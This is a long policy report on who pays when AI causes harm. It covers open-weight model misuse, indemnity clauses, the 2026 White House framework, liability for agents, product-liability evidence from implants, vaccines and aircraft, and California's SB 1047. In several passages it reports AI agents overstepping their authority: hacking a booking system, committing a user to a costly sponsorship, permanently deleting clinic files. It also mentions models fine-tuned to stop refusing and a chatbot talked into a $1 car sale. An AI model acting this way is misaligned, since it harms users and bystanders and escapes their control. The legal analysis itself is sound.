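Arnold warns that victims tend to sue the smaller companies closest to the harm, which are often less able to prevent it than the developer. In this case the smaller company was better able to prevent it, but it may be unable to pay, especially if its insurance excludes AI. Arnold recommends joint and several liability, which would make the developer pay for the supplier's mistake if the supplier went bankrupt. That seems unfair, though it would give developers a reason to check who their customers are and what those customers switch off. The law professor Anat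 Lior divides responsibility similarly in the Axios article, saying that frontier companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility and that hosts and deployers may owe a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

### A stranger changes an open-weight model

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a stranger downloads them and fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new examples) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The stranger then uses it to attack a water plant.

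Once a developer publishes a model, it can't watch what people ask, close an account or recall the copies, so it has to take any useful precautions beforehand. It can test how dangerous the model becomes once someone strips out the safeguards, remove hazardous material from the training data, or decide not to publish. If those precautions are too weak, the plant's own security staff may be the only people left who could easily prevent the attack. The stranger may be anonymous or poor, so the developer may be the only defendant with money.

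The developer can argue that the stranger committed a deliberate crime and had substantially altered the product. The plaintiffs would answer that the alteration was foreseeable, because people publish weights so that others can modify them. Causation may be the developer's best defense. If an equally capable model was already free to download, the stranger could have used that one, and the plaintiffs can't easily show that this release made a difference. Each developer of such a model could make the same argument by pointing to the others.

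If legislators make developers pay for everything that strangers do with copies the developers can't control, few companies will publish a capable model. But if the law exempts open-weight models, a developer can avoid liability by publishing its model's weights.

| | Hosted access | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer earns | $100 million | $80 million |
| Expected harm from misuse | $30 million | $60 million |
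| Developer keeps if it pays for all misuse | $70 million | $20 million |
| Developer keeps if open models are exempt | $70 million | $80 million |

With the exemption, the developer publishes the weights, although this doubles the expected harm. That is a bad result unless researchers, small firms and others who use the free model gain at least $50 million. If they gain $90 million, open release is better for society by $40 million, but a developer that has to pay for all misuse will still keep the model on its own servers.

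Ordinary negligence falls between these rules. A court would ask whether publishing the weights was reasonable given what strangers would predictably do with them, and could count the benefits to outsiders. Ramakrishnan's argument that a release can itself be careless matters most here, because release is the last decision the developer controls. But a jury would have to estimate the numbers in the table, which would be difficult.

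Developers can also lose control of a model's weights, as Meta did when LLaMA's weights leaked a week after the model was announced. Arnold points out that making developers strictly liable for misuse of stolen models would encourage better security, but could also encourage them to publish their weights, because public weights can't be stolen. Arnold suggests strict liability for both stolen and published weights, softened either by a safe harbor that developers could apply for or by limiting the rule to the largest companies, which would leave out smaller open-source projects. Another option is to give researchers subsidized access to models on secure government-backed computers, which would preserve some of the benefits of openness without releasing the weights.

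The size exemption would protect most hobbyists and universities, but it would also exempt a small company that publishes something dangerous. No American rule will have much effect on a foreign developer with no assets in the United States. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead stop treating the developer as the manufacturer once a third party has "substantially altered" the model. If light fine-tuning counts as a substantial alteration, that exception would free the developer in the water plant case from liability.

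### Moving liability by contract

Developers also use contracts to decide who pays. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 contain the usual clauses. They offer the service "as is" and limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months. They require arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions, unless the user opts out within 30 days. A business that uses the service must also indemnify (reimburse) OpenAI for claims that outsiders bring over the business's use.

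Such a promise can undo a jury's decision about who pays. Suppose a jury orders the developer to pay the clinic's patient $400,000 for its 20% share of the fault. If the file-management company has agreed to indemnify the developer, it has to reimburse the developer for that $400,000 on top of paying its own share. The patient still gets the money, but the developer loses nothing from its own mistake unless the file-management company goes bankrupt.

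This isn't necessarily bad when the customer controls the risk and gets a lower price in return. A supplier that insists on switching off a safeguard should arguably cover the consequences. Arnold worries that a handful of developers own the models everyone wants, so they can push liability onto small firms that can neither prevent the harm nor pay for it. Arnold wants Congress to restrict these clauses but leave developers free to indemnify their customers. Some developers, including OpenAI since 2023, already indemnify customers against copyright claims, but those indemnities don't cover injuries to patients.

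Meta's license for Llama 3, an open-weight model it released in 2024, also requires anyone who uses or distributes the model to indemnify Meta. The clause may help Meta recover money from a large company that builds a product on Llama, but not from an anonymous criminal.

### The White House recommendation

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to write a version of the toolmaker argument into federal law. Its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which has no legal force, recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the 2005 federal law that protects gun manufacturers from many lawsuits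 over shootings. Florida's attorney general, by contrast, wants heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

The recommendation would still let states enforce general laws against developers, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, as Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) explains. Because negligence is also a general law, and damages compensate a victim rather than penalize a defendant, a court could conclude that ordinary tort suits survive. But it could also conclude that making a company pay for a shooting penalizes it for the shooter's crime. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* describes the shield's exact scope as unclear,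 and most of the important cases would depend on which reading courts adopt.

Tran (2026) argues in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* that the line between design and third-party conduct is hard to draw, because a chatbot's answer depends on both the developer's choices and the user's messages. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, for example, the shooting was a third party's crime, but the plaintiffs are suing over how OpenAI built ChatGPT, handled a warning and let a banned user return.

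Tran expects the first effect to be on legislatures. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a protocol for users in crisis, and a court can check whether a company had one regardless of what the user did. A law that required developers to keep monitoring users and adjusting their safeguards would be easier to attack as punishing developers for what users do. States might therefore write only narrow rules. Tran concedes that narrow rules could be more precise and effective, but companies would have less reason to respond to new kinds of misuse, which such rules can't cover in advance.

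### Dividing responsibility for agents

Cooper and colleagues note that the framework barely addresses AI that acts without human authority. If a user asks an agent to book a fitness class and the agent hacks the booking system, the user has not asked for anything unlawful. The proposed shield would cover the developer only if the law treated the agent's hacking as the user's act.

Yao proposes deciding such questions by how much of the planning the human did. If the human directed each step, the AI was a tool, and ordinary product liability applies. If the human set a goal and the agent chose how to reach it, the human isn't automatically responsible for the agent's methods, much as someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't responsible for the contractor's. If the agent pursued a goal that nobody gave it, the user owes nothing and the developer is liable for a defective design.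 When a professional follows an AI's advice, as when a lawyer files a brief with invented cases, liability depends on whether the developer made the uncertainty clear.

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had approved the goal but not the method. Yao would ask whether the agent's makers should have required confirmation before it made a large financial commitment. If so, they may be liable, though Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent full authority to spend his money. In the clinic's case, the receptionist wanted tidier files and the agent chose permanent deletion, so under Yao's test the developer or the software supplier would probably be liable.

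Courts would rely on the agent's log, a record of its instructions, steps and approvals. This is more practical than trying to determine what a user secretly intended or what happened inside a neural network. Developers would also have a clear way to protect themselves, by requiring approval before an agent does anything irreversible, expensive or harmful to outsiders.

The main weakness is that users would pay less if they left the planning to the agent. Someone who wants a competitor's customer list could tell an agent to "find new clients" and avoid checking how it does so. Yao's rule about people who knowingly grant broad authority covers some of this, but a court would have to infer what the user knew from a deliberately vague instruction. The log may also be missing. Yao would then let courts assume the facts least favorable to whoever controlled it. That works when a company hosts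 its own agent, but for an open-weight model, the only log may be on the user's computer.

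## Does liability make products safer, and does it slow innovation?

In theory, liability makes companies more careful and leads them to hold back some products. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI developers, so the best evidence comes from medical devices, small aircraft and vaccines. In those industries, moderate liability appears to have encouraged research, while large and unpredictable liability drove some companies out of the market. The evidence on whether liability made products safer is weaker.

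### Research and new products

Having to pay for injuries may lead a company to do less research, because new products can bring lawsuits, or more, because safer products bring fewer. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using the cost of their liability insurance to measure their exposure. At average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but at very high costs it reduced research.

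The main weakness is that these companies differed in many other ways. A company that does a lot of research launches more new products, which may attract more lawsuits, so the research could be causing the liability costs. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, acknowledged that causality is hard to sort out, and emphasized the damage done by very high costs more than the 15% figure would suggest.

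High liability might discourage new products partly because courts may judge unfamiliar risks more harshly. Viscusi asked a group of state judges to choose between two drugs on behalf of a drug company. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Most of the judges (57%) chose the old drug, although it was probably more dangerous, and explained that companies get less blame for well-known hazards. The choice was hypothetical, but the risks of a frontier model are far more uncertain than those of the new drug.

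Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, could test cause and effect better because states changed their laws at different times. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced or removed limits on damages for non-financial losses such as pain and suffering. These limits reduce what doctors can lose when patients sue. While a limit was in force, inventors in the state patented about 14% fewer medical instruments, or about 24 a year instead of 28 in a typical state. The drop was largest in fields such as surgery and orthopedics, where patients sue most often. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments didn't fall, so a general decline in inventing probably wasn't the cause.

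Galasso and Luo attribute the result to doctors' demand for new tools. Suppose a safer surgical tool costs $50 more per operation and cuts the chance of a bad outcome from 2% to 1%. If a bad outcome costs the surgeon $10,000, the tool saves $100 per operation on average, so it is worth buying. If a limit on damages reduces that cost to $4,000, the tool saves only $40, so the surgeon doesn't buy it and inventors have less reason to develop it. The same limit makes surgeons more willing to use a tool that is riskier but works better, so it could have either increased or reduced innovation overall.

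This study concerns the liability of people who use the devices, though it is sometimes taken as evidence about manufacturers' liability. For AI, it is more relevant to deployers than to developers. If the clinic's software supplier had to pay for whatever its agent deleted, it would pay extra for an agent that keeps backups, and developers would compete to build one. Patents are also a poor measure of safety work in AI, since a developer can make a model refuse a dangerous request without patenting anything.

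### When companies leave the market

Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s, used a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont earned a few thousand dollars in total from the sales. When the implants began to break apart in patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

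DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses patents from 1985 to 1995 to measure the effect on the companies that had depended on these suppliers. After Vitek's bankruptcy in 1990, patents on implants fell by 36% relative to patents on other medical devices. The figure excludes jaw and breast implants, the two kinds at the center of the litigation, so the fall was in patents on products such as heart valves and artificial joints. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could get materials elsewhere more easily. That makes it less likely that the cause was a fall in patients' demand for implants.

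The paper's model shows why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Suppose no implant maker will pay more than $100 for a batch of polymer, demand falls steadily as the price rises, and making the polymer costs almost nothing. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging $50. If it expects each batch to bring $40 in legal costs, it charges $70 and sells less. Once the expected legal costs reach $100, it can't profit from selling to implant makers, so it stops selling to them and keeps its other customers. DuPont could do this easily because implants were a negligible part of its business, and its own research didn't suffer.

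Congress exempted suppliers in 1998 if they took no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patents recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They didn't subtract the injuries those devices might have caused, so the figure doesn't show that the public was worse off overall. The case is also little help in comparing strict liability with negligence, because DuPont already had a good legal defense as a supplier of raw material. The business wasn't worth having because proving that defense cost thousands of times DuPont's revenue from the implants.

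Some vaccine makers left the market because of lawsuits over products they had designed themselves. In the early 1980s, parents began suing over brain damage that they attributed to the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), lawsuits over this vaccine rose from a total of nine in 1978–1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and two of its three American makers withdrew. A 1985 Cato Institute article criticized a $1.3 million verdict based on the argument that the country should have been using a different vaccine, which its maker had abandoned.

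Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Under the act:

- A family first brings its claim against the government, in the Court of Federal Claims, and doesn't have to prove that anybody was at fault.
- A table lists the recognized side effects of each vaccine and how soon they appear. If a child's injury fits the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it.
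- A tax on each dose pays for the awards, which include at most $250,000 for pain and suffering.
- A family that dislikes the outcome can reject it and sue the manufacturer, as the law firm Reminger explains. In *Bruesewitz*, however, the Supreme Court held that the act rules out claims over a vaccine's design.

The scheme kept compensation and safety regulation but removed most of the pressure that lawsuits put on vaccine design. It also let the government decide which injuries count. In 1995 officials narrowed the table's definition of one brain injury, and because of that change, a family whose son had a lasting seizure disorder lost its claim three years later.

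Philipson, Sun and Goldman, in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, found that the scheme lowered vaccine prices without affecting safety. They argue that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve vaccines before sale, already required as much safety as manufacturers would provide, so liability only raised prices. That is plausible, though serious side effects are so rare that a small decline in safety would be hard to detect.

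Small aircraft are the third well-known example, but it is less clear in this case how much liability was to blame. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small planes in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. Cessna and Beech, two of the main manufacturers, had stopped making small planes and blamed lawsuits. They could be sued over any plane they had ever built, including planes from the 1930s. Viscusi has written that victims sued in 90% of crashes, although pilot error causes 85% of them. The 90% figure may be too high, because another estimate is that about a third of accidents led to litigation.

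The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims over planes and parts more than 18 years old. Pilots' associations lobbied for it because they wanted manufacturers to come back, even though their own members would lose the right to sue. Cessna and Beech did come back, but by 2003 shipments had reached only 2,137 planes, or 12% of the 1978 figure. Either liability was only one cause of the decline, or the remaining liability on newer planes was still holding production down.

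### Safety

The most direct evidence that lawsuits lead to safer products comes from *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), which followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending itself against mass litigation over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. Competitors selling the same type of device also slowed down, though by less. The effect didn't spread to other types of device, and it disappeared soon after the litigation ended.

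Devices that companies introduced during and after the litigation were less likely to be involved in deaths and injuries than earlier ones. Companies also filed more safety-related patents. But companies tend to be sued after their devices hurt people, and those injuries are a good reason to improve the devices whether or not anyone sues.

To separate the two, Galasso and Luo used a database in which the FDA kept some reports of device failures hidden from the public for 20 years. Lawsuits were less likely when the reports were hidden, so they could compare devices with similar problems but different chances of litigation. They again found that litigation reduced the number of new products. The evidence that it improved safety is less rigorous, because it comes mainly from before-and-after comparisons of devices. The hidden database also suggests that liability depends on disclosure. If developers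 had kept their models' 2026 intrusions secret, few of the victims would have known whom to sue.

The aircraft law appeared to have the opposite effect. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that a plane's chance of having an accident fell by about 11% once its owner could no longer sue the manufacturer. The published version puts the figure at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The planes were at least 18 years old and had been designed long before their owners lost the right to sue, so the study can't show that manufacturers build safer planes when nobody can sue them.

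The study measures the response of owners and pilots, who have more reason to avoid a crash if they can't sue after one. It compares planes on either side of the 18-year limit, before and after the law, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Owners retired old planes sooner, and pilots flew less at night and were more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts. A second test, using only planes that turned 18 after the law passed, found almost the same fall in accidents.

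The result has some weaknesses. In a comparison of only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes, the fall in accidents was of a similar size but not statistically significant. When accidents were divided by severity, the whole improvement came from minor accidents. These make up just 12% of the total, so they would have had to disappear almost completely, an effect the paper itself describes as too large to be believable. The paper also found no fall in serious accidents, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate that the law prevented about 58 deaths a year.

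Congress also treated bystanders differently. AVweb's *GARA* notes that people on the ground can still sue the manufacturer of an old plane that hits them. They have no influence over how carefully the pilot flies. For AI, the study is a reason to worry that full compensation would make *users* careless, for example by giving an agent access to files it doesn't need, but it is not a reason to deny compensation to the clinic's patient.

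Viscusi's review cites a broader study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who found that state laws limiting liability led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. This figure covers all accidents except those involving motor vehicles and combines several types of reform, so it is weak evidence about product liability in particular. The states that passed these laws may also have differed from the others in ways that affected accidents.

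Viscusi also compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, and found no sign that punitive damages reduced toxic chemical accidents, accidental deaths or several other harms. That is discouraging for Weil's plan to charge developers for near misses. Viscusi's explanation is that existing awards are too erratic for companies to plan around. Weil could reply that awards based on a formula would be more predictable, but juries would still have to estimate the numbers that go into the formula.

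### What AI companies changed after being sued

In October 2024, the same week that Megan Garcia sued it, Character.AI announced new safety measures, including stricter settings for minors and a notice after an hour of continuous use. It introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. In October 2025 it announced it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, block ChatGPT at certain hours and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress.

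The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but the timing doesn't prove it, because the companies faced other pressures at the same time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered several companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. California passed its companion chatbot law in October. Character.AI announced its ban the day after two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons.

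Bad publicity alone can lead companies to fix or withdraw a product. In 2021 Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. After news coverage caused an outcry, Amazon quickly blocked similar answers. A Chevrolet dealer disabled its chatbot after users got it to "sell" a $70,000 car for $1. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes both incidents without mentioning a lawsuit. Galasso and Luo cite similar evidence from medicine, where media coverage of accidents with CT scanners led the whole industry to develop more features that limit radiation.

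Timing can also hide the effect of liability. A developer that adds a safeguard for fear of being sued does so before any lawsuit, and the lawsuits this prevents aren't counted. Comparing companies that have been sued with similar companies that haven't would be a better test, but it would probably still understate the effect, because companies also learn from the complaints against their competitors. After Vitek's bankruptcy, for example, suppliers that hadn't been sued also stopped selling to implant makers.

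It is also hard to say whether the new safeguards work. Parental controls help only if a parent turns them on, and they would not have protected the adults in the ChatGPT cases. Character.AI's ban probably reduces the harm its app does to minors, but some minors may move to a chatbot with weaker protections. To find out, researchers would need to know what happened to the teenagers as well as which features the companies announced.

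### How closely does AI resemble these industries?

| | Who bears the risk | Who gets the benefit | How easily companies can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant materials | Patients | Patients and implant makers, with almost nothing for the supplier | Very easily |
| Small aircraft | Mostly the people on board | Mostly owners and passengers | With difficulty, because planes are the main business |
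| Vaccines | The people vaccinated | Those people and everyone they would have infected | Easily for a drug company with other products |
| Frontier AI | Users and bystanders | Developers, customers and people who pay nothing | With difficulty, although dropping a risky use is easy |

Galasso and Luo suggest that what happened with implants could happen with AI. They expect large suppliers to withdraw when harms are hard to predict and when many of their customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if sued. Both conditions apply to AI. Plaintiffs can also sue AI suppliers, as they sued DuPont. In *Garcia*, the judge kept Google in the case as the possible maker of a defective component.

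But DuPont could leave the implant market with almost no effect on its revenue, whereas a frontier developer that stopped selling access to its models would have little business left. It is more likely to drop particular customers or uses, and Character.AI's ban on minors can be seen as an example. Whether such a withdrawal is good depends on what users lose. Few people will regret the loss of romantic role-play for 14-year-olds, but if developers stopped answering medical questions, many patients with no other source of advice would be worse off. The implant suppliers that stayed in the market demanded indemnities and proof of insurance from their customers, and AI developers already demand indemnities from theirs. Companies that publish open-weight models are closer to DuPont's position, because they may earn nothing from the people who download them and can stop publishing.

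The vaccine scheme is the precedent most favorable to immunity, but it fits AI poorly. Congress acted when almost nobody was left to make a vaccine that nearly every child needed, and AI has no comparable shortage of developers. Philipson and colleagues' reason for thinking that liability added nothing to vaccine safety doesn't apply either, because no American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation has suggested no-fault compensation as one option for harm by AI agents. It would help victims who can't prove carelessness, but somebody would have to write a table of the harms it covers. This would be harder for agents than for vaccines, which have a short list of known side effects, because agents can do things as different as deleting a medical record and hacking a gym's booking system.

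Medical devices may be the best guide to how liability for ordinary injuries would affect AI. Litigation over devices slowed new products for a while, and the later products seem to have been safer. A hosted model is much easier to fix than a device because the developer can update it for everyone at once without waiting for the FDA. An AI developer is therefore less likely to go seven years without a new product, and has less excuse for leaving a known problem in place.

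All of these studies rely on injuries or patents that are frequent enough to count statistically. None tests whether liability would prevent a rare disaster that costs more than the developer owns. Legislators have only theory to guide them on that question, and it predicts that a developer with too little money or insurance will take too few precautions.

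## What did California's SB 1047 say about liability, and why was it vetoed?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that didn't. It would not have imposed strict liability or given people injured by a model a new right to sue.

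### What the bill required

As sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, if the computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and the computing power for it cost more than $10 million.

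The main duties concerned "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

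The model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It didn't define "mass casualties", but one clinic patient in intensive care would clearly not have qualified.

The bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and put the protocol into practice before training a model. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause or enable critical harm and take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not release the model. For the largest models, this ban would have settled the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan over whether a release can be careless in itself. The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general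 within 72 hours.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. This meant stopping the model's training and turning off every copy the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's computers.

### What the attorney general could do

Only the attorney general could sue over a breach of these duties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power could owe up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The harm didn't have to be a critical harm, so a violation that caused a single death could be enough.

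The attorney general could also ask for an injunction, damages and, in cases of malice or similar misconduct, punitive damages. The February version mentioned damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final version listed only "monetary damages", which left it unclear whether victims would receive the money.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how good its safety protocol was, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how carefully it had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The standard was otherwise that of ordinary negligence, with the state as plaintiff.

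The bill would also have stopped developers from using contracts to pass their liability under it to customers, so an indemnity like the one the clinic's software supplier signed would have been void. If related companies had structured themselves unreasonably to escape liability, a court could have made them all pay. But the bill didn't require insurance, so neither clause would have helped an injured person if the whole group couldn't pay.

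The bill would have left victims' existing rights under tort law unchanged. Employees could have asked a court for an injunction if a developer punished them for reporting dangers to the state, but that provision would not have compensated people harmed by a model.

### How the liability terms changed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, required more certainty from developers. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, even after other people modified it. A developer that could exclude this possibility certified so under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it needed a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical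 harm.

Legislators later renamed this certificate a "limited duty exemption", and an Assembly committee then proposed removing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Wiener added the $100 million minimum so that the bill would not cover startups. To reassure open-source developers, he also promised to clarify that they would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

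The largest changes to the bill came on August 15, after Anthropic (2024) sent a legislator a detailed list of requests on July 23. Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators shifted it from enforcing safety rules in advance to holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. It argued that researchers were still working out how best to prevent AI catastrophes, so the state might require the wrong measures. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

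Other critics had asked for some of the same changes. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), had objected in April to the perjury clause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) complained that nobody could tell what "reasonable assurance" meant, if not certainty.

| | February | August | Who asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | Reasonable care | Andreessen Horowitz called the old term vague; Anthropic proposed using the protocol to judge reasonable care |
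| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties | CalChamber, Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic |
| Fines based on the model's cost | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | For any violation | Apparently nobody; Anthropic objected |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a new board | Anthropic wanted the division abolished |

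The change to a reasonable care standard made the bill more predictable, because courts have applied that standard for centuries. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says the change probably also made the bill less rigorous about safety.

Under the August amendments, the attorney general could no longer sue for the large fines before any harm occurred, but could still ask for an injunction against any violation, such as a missing safety protocol. People often describe the amendments as ending both kinds of lawsuit. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) called the injunction power narrower than the earlier ones but "still a vector for overreach".

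However, a good reason to keep it is that Anthropic's original plan relied on developers' fear of paying damages after a catastrophe, which does little to deter a developer without the assets to pay them.

### Did it punish developers for any misuse?

After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other trade associations told Newsom that it imposed liability "regardless of culpability". They compared it to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around the engine, and holding the designer automatically liable for any harm.

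The bill's text doesn't support this. Suppose a stranger fine-tunes an open-weight model and uses it to attack a water plant, causing $600 million of damage. The attorney general would have to prove that the developer violated one of its duties, for example by never testing how dangerous the model became after fine-tuning. A developer that had tested it properly and reasonably concluded that the risk was low would owe nothing for the same damage. The bill also prohibited only unreasonable risks, so releasing a model could be reasonable even if the developer could not rule out catastrophe completely, which the trade groups had questioned.

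Opponents were right that developers would have to think about what strangers might do with their models. The required tests had to address later modifications to the model, so a developer could be liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime, as is also possible under ordinary negligence law. But the clause defining which modified copies counted was badly drafted. Read literally, it left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which are the ones a criminal is most likely to make.

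The trade groups also complained that "critical harm" included automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign qualified only if it caused mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparably severe.

Meta made a more careful version of the misuse argument in June. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a Politico newsletter. A company that can't prevent a harm hasn't failed to take reasonable care. But Meta could reasonably worry that after a catastrophe, a jury would find a precaution that looked obvious in hindsight.

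Sherman also said the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), likewise told Newsom that nobody had standards for measuring the risks. This was largely true, and Anthropic agreed that the science was young. The final bill required developers to consider industry practice and official guidance but didn't name a test they had to pass. Developers could therefore choose their own methods, without knowing whether a court would approve of them.

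In its July letter, Anthropic responded to the argument that AI developers, like toolmakers, shouldn't be liable for misuse of their products. It said courts rightly don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it, and saw the bill mostly as a clarification of existing tort law.

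### Startups and open models

The startup incubator Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) correctly replied on July 1 that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not be a crime. Andreessen Horowitz argued more convincingly that executives would have to swear to estimates of very uncertain risks and would protect themselves by listing every danger they could think of. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

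Andreessen Horowitz also called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because several AI startups had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to spending on computing power for one model, not to money raised. The firm also argued that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. Under the final text, a small company that adapted a model was not its "developer" and had none of a developer's duties.

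Another trade group, NetChoice (2024), warned that it would be difficult or impossible to work out the average market price of computing power, on which the threshold depended. The final bill allowed developers to make their own reasonable estimate.

The bill could still have affected startups indirectly. If Meta decided that publishing its next model was too risky, small companies that couldn't afford to train their own would lose a free one. The bill did not ban open release, and the final text made clear that developers only had to be able to shut down models they still controlled. But the duty of care would have been a greater burden on developers of open-weight models, who have to take all their precautions before release. Mozilla (2024), writing with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, asked legislators to divide responsibility according to what each company could do to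 prevent harm. The bill did this for shutdowns, but it placed the duty to prevent catastrophes almost entirely on the original developer.

The bill would have had little effect at first. In July, Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 calculations. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so many more models would soon cross that threshold. The state could have raised the threshold from 2027, and the separate $100 million cost test would still have excluded cheaper models.

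Opponents also predicted that companies would leave. Google wrote that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters. But the bill defined a developer without reference to location, so a company that still sold its model in California probably could not have avoided the law by moving its head office to Texas.

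### The case for the bill

Wiener mainly argued that the bill required little that was new. The large developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models for serious dangers, and anyone harmed by a model could already sue under tort law. He argued that a statute would stop companies from dropping their promises when their leaders changed or competition increased. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the bill.

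He overstated his case when he described the bill's liability terms as much narrower than existing law. In the same letter, he wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Anthropic read the July text differently, and the final text let the state seek an injunction even without a catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz was right that fines of 10% and 30% went beyond anything in tort law.

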